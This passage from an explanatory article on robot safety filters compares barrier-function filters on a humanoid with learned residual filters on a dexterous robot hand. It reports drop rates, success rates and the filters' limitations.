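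The humanoid experiment supports combining a filter with constrained training. It does not show that the filter can replace constrained training, because the team did not test the filter on a humanoid policy trained without constraints. The Kinova test did use an unconstrained policy, but the Kinova is an arm bolted to a table, so it doesn't have to balance.

### What the filter has to know

Constrained training needs a simulator and a list of limits in advance, but nothing extra on the robot afterwards. If a limit changes, the policy must be retrained. The filter can apply a new limit immediately, but it needs an accurate model of the robot and fresh measurements hundreds of times per second.

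Even the mass listed in the H1's official description file was wrong, by more than 8 kilograms, or over a tenth of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model by hand and added a disturbance observer, a program that compares expected and measured motion and treats the difference as an outside force. The observer's estimate lags when a foot hits the ground, and they think this lag contributed to the remaining speed violations.

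They also prove that if unmodelled forces change a joint's acceleration by at most $\bar\delta$, the joint exceeds its speed limit by at most $\bar\delta/\alpha$. For an acceleration error of 5 rad/s² and a rate constant $\alpha$ of 10 per second, the excess is at most 0.5 rad/s. Engineers who know the size of the error can lower the limit by that amount.

Other teams have tried to reduce the information the filter needs. *SHIELD* (2025) leaves a humanoid's learned walking controller unchanged and filters only the instructions about where to walk. The filter needs a model of how closely the robot follows those instructions, learned from recordings of the real robot. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a filter only during simulated training, because humanoids have noisy measurements and limited computing power. It reports that the policy stays safe without the filter. On the Crazyflie drone, by contrast,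 every policy trained with a filter still broke its limits once the filter was off. Muraccioli and colleagues had enough computing power to finish their calculation in about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available per command.

### A hand with no usable model

When a robot hand turns an object, its fingertips slide, stick and lose contact, and a small change in friction can determine whether the object falls. Engineers have built barrier functions for robot hands, but only with simplified models. Chuang, Shah and colleagues therefore trained a filter by trial and error in simulation (*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, 2026).

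The robot was a LEAP hand with 16 joints, mounted on an arm. It had to move a knife, a lightbulb, a rubber duck or a wineglass to one target position and orientation after another, without dropping it. The knife, duck and wineglass were 3D-printed plastic. Each object had its own task policy, which took 28 to 42 hours to train in simulation. The team then froze these policies and trained a filter for each in about four hours.

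The filter follows ResSafe, a method that Qu and colleagues developed in 2026 for humanoids. Like the residual policies that improve task skill, it adds a correction $\delta$ to the frozen policy's action, but its reward depends only on safety and on the size of the correction. ResSafe gives the robot $1 - \lambda\|\delta\|^2$ for each step until a safety violation ends the episode, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for corrections. With large corrections this reward can become negative, which would encourage early failure, as it would with Constraints as Terminations. ResSafe counters this with a large penalty for failure. Chuang and colleagues instead use a reward that is always positive:

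$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\|\delta\|^2/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of joints and $w$ sets the penalty for corrections. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and the filter changes each joint's action by 0.2, on a scale where the largest action is 1. The reward for that step is 0.98 instead of 1. At 20 steps per second, one second of such corrections reduces the total reward by about 0.4 points. Dropping the object halfway through a 20-second episode reduces it by up to 200 points, before discounting. The filter therefore learns to make corrections that prevent drops and to avoid those that make no difference.

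During training, $w$ varied randomly between 0 and 2 from one episode to the next, and the filter received $w$ as an input. Operators can therefore adjust how cautious the filter is without retraining it. The filter intervenes most at 0, where corrections carry no penalty, and stays closest to the frozen policy at 2.

### Fallback, closest action or constant correction

Chuang and colleagues compared this residual filter with two others that use a learned safety value $Q(x,u)$, which estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have in the future if it takes action $u$ in state $x$ and then acts as safely as it can. In this experiment, the margin is 0.3 m minus the object's distance from the hand, so a negative $Q$ predicts a drop.

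A least-restrictive filter works like the recovery switch on the surgical arm: it leaves the task policy in control until the value of its action reaches zero, then switches to a fallback policy. A closest-action filter, which Oh, Lidard and colleagues introduced in *Safety with Agency* (2025) to assist human racing drivers, changes the action more gradually:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \ge \beta\, Q(x,u_{\text{safe}})$$

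Here $u_{\text{task}}$ is the task policy's action and $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy's. The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the best available margin that the robot must keep. Suppose the fallback action has a value of 0.10, the task action has a value of 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.9. The least-restrictive filter allows the task action because 0.02 is positive. The closest-action filter makes the smallest change to the task action that raises its value to 0.09. Chuang and colleagues approximated this by testing 16 actions between the task action and the fallback.

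They compared the filters in simulation, testing each on 51,200 goals with the rubber duck. A goal counted as reached if the duck came within 2 cm and about 23 degrees of the target at any moment, even if the hand then dropped it.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Residual, $w = 0.5$ | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
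| Closest action, $\beta = 0.95$ | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Closest action, $\beta = 0.9$ | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Least restrictive | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

The residual filter halved the number of drops and lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. The closest-action filter prevented nearly as many drops but lowered the success rate by ten points. The least-restrictive filter lowered it even more and prevented few drops. The amount of intervention does not explain the difference, because the residual filter changed actions by an average of 15 per cent of the maximum, while the least-restrictive filter and the more cautious closest-action filter both changed them by 17 per cent.

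Chuang and colleagues suggest that timing may explain this result. Objects often slipped from grips that looked stable after a barely visible finger movement. Filters based on a safety value have to predict the slip before they intervene, while the residual filter constantly makes small adjustments. But the test used a single object in simulation, and the team built and tuned all the filters themselves. The closest-action filter may do much better on robots whose failures are easier to predict, such as a car approaching a wall.

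### Drops over 4,800 goals

The team tested the policies on the physical hand with and without the residual filter, using all four objects and six wrist orientations. One set of policies received the object's position from motion capture, in which eight cameras tracked markers on the object. The other set used only a depth camera on the wrist. Each row of the table covers 1,200 goals.

| Input and filter | Goals reached | Drops | Goals reached before first drop, out of 50 |
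|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, no filter | 95.2% | 16 | 31.8 |
| Motion capture, filter | 91.5% | 4 | 42.9 |
| Wrist camera, no filter | 71.8% | 88 | 17.8 |
| Wrist camera, filter | 66.7% | 46 | 26.0 |

With motion capture, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the hand reached 44 fewer goals, or between three and four fewer for each drop prevented. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a real wineglass but not for a rubber duck, which accounted for 29 of the 44 lost goals. The reduction in drops is unlikely to be due to chance. If each run had to end at the first drop, the hand would have reached more goals with the filter than without it.

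With the wrist camera, the filter reduced wineglass drops from 51 to 40 and drops of the other three objects from 37 to 6. The camera-based policy sometimes misjudged the wineglass's position badly, and the filter relied on the same images.

When the arm swung the hand around during rotation, the hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. But in 3 of the 10 filtered trials with the lightbulb held high above the palm, the hand stopped rotating it. When the arm was still, the hand never dropped the lightbulb, with or without the filter, but the filter reduced rotation by about 40 per cent. The filter receives no reward for rotation and is not given the target, so it can favour holding the object still.

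The filter did worst on tasks that neither it nor the policy had been trained on. The hand had to pick up and flip the wineglass, screw in the lightbulb until it lit, or pick up the duck and set it upright. The hand succeeded in 18 of 25 attempts without the filter and 12 of 25 with it, even though the team had set the filter to intervene less than in the main test. The difference could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to expect a filter to help with unfamiliar tasks.

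The reward used to train the task policies already included a penalty for drops. Chuang and colleagues argue that a larger penalty would require retraining each policy for a day or more, and that the right size would be hard to find. They did not train a policy with a larger penalty, so the experiment shows that a filter can make a finished policy safer without retraining, but not that it works better than training for safety from the start.

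### Hazards the filter cannot see

A filter can rely on a wrong estimate of the robot's position. If a camera overestimates the distance to a wall by 5 cm, a filter with a rate constant of 2 still allows the robot to hit the wall at 0.1 m/s. A learned filter's estimate of the danger can also be wrong even when its measurements are correct. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) warn in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that such errors are inevitable and weaken any guarantee the filter offers.

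The filter also protects only against hazards someone has specified. The hand's filter defines danger as an object more than 0.3 m away, so crushing a glass counts as safe. Adding limits can create conflicts between them. On uneven ground, the H1's optimisation sometimes found no command that satisfied all its limits. The robot then either damped its motors or followed the unfiltered policy with capped torque, and neither option has the filter's guarantee.

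Even a perfect filter may leave the task unfinished. If a policy steers an arm straight towards a target behind a wall, then near the wall the permitted command closest to the policy's is almost no movement. The arm gets stuck there because the filter compares individual commands and does not plan a way round. This is usually harmless for an arm on a bench, which a person can restart, but a humanoid in mid-stride may fall if it tries to stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) therefore trains a separate policy for emergency stops, along with networks that estimate whether a stop is possible from the robot's current position. If a stop is not possible, the robot damps its motors instead.
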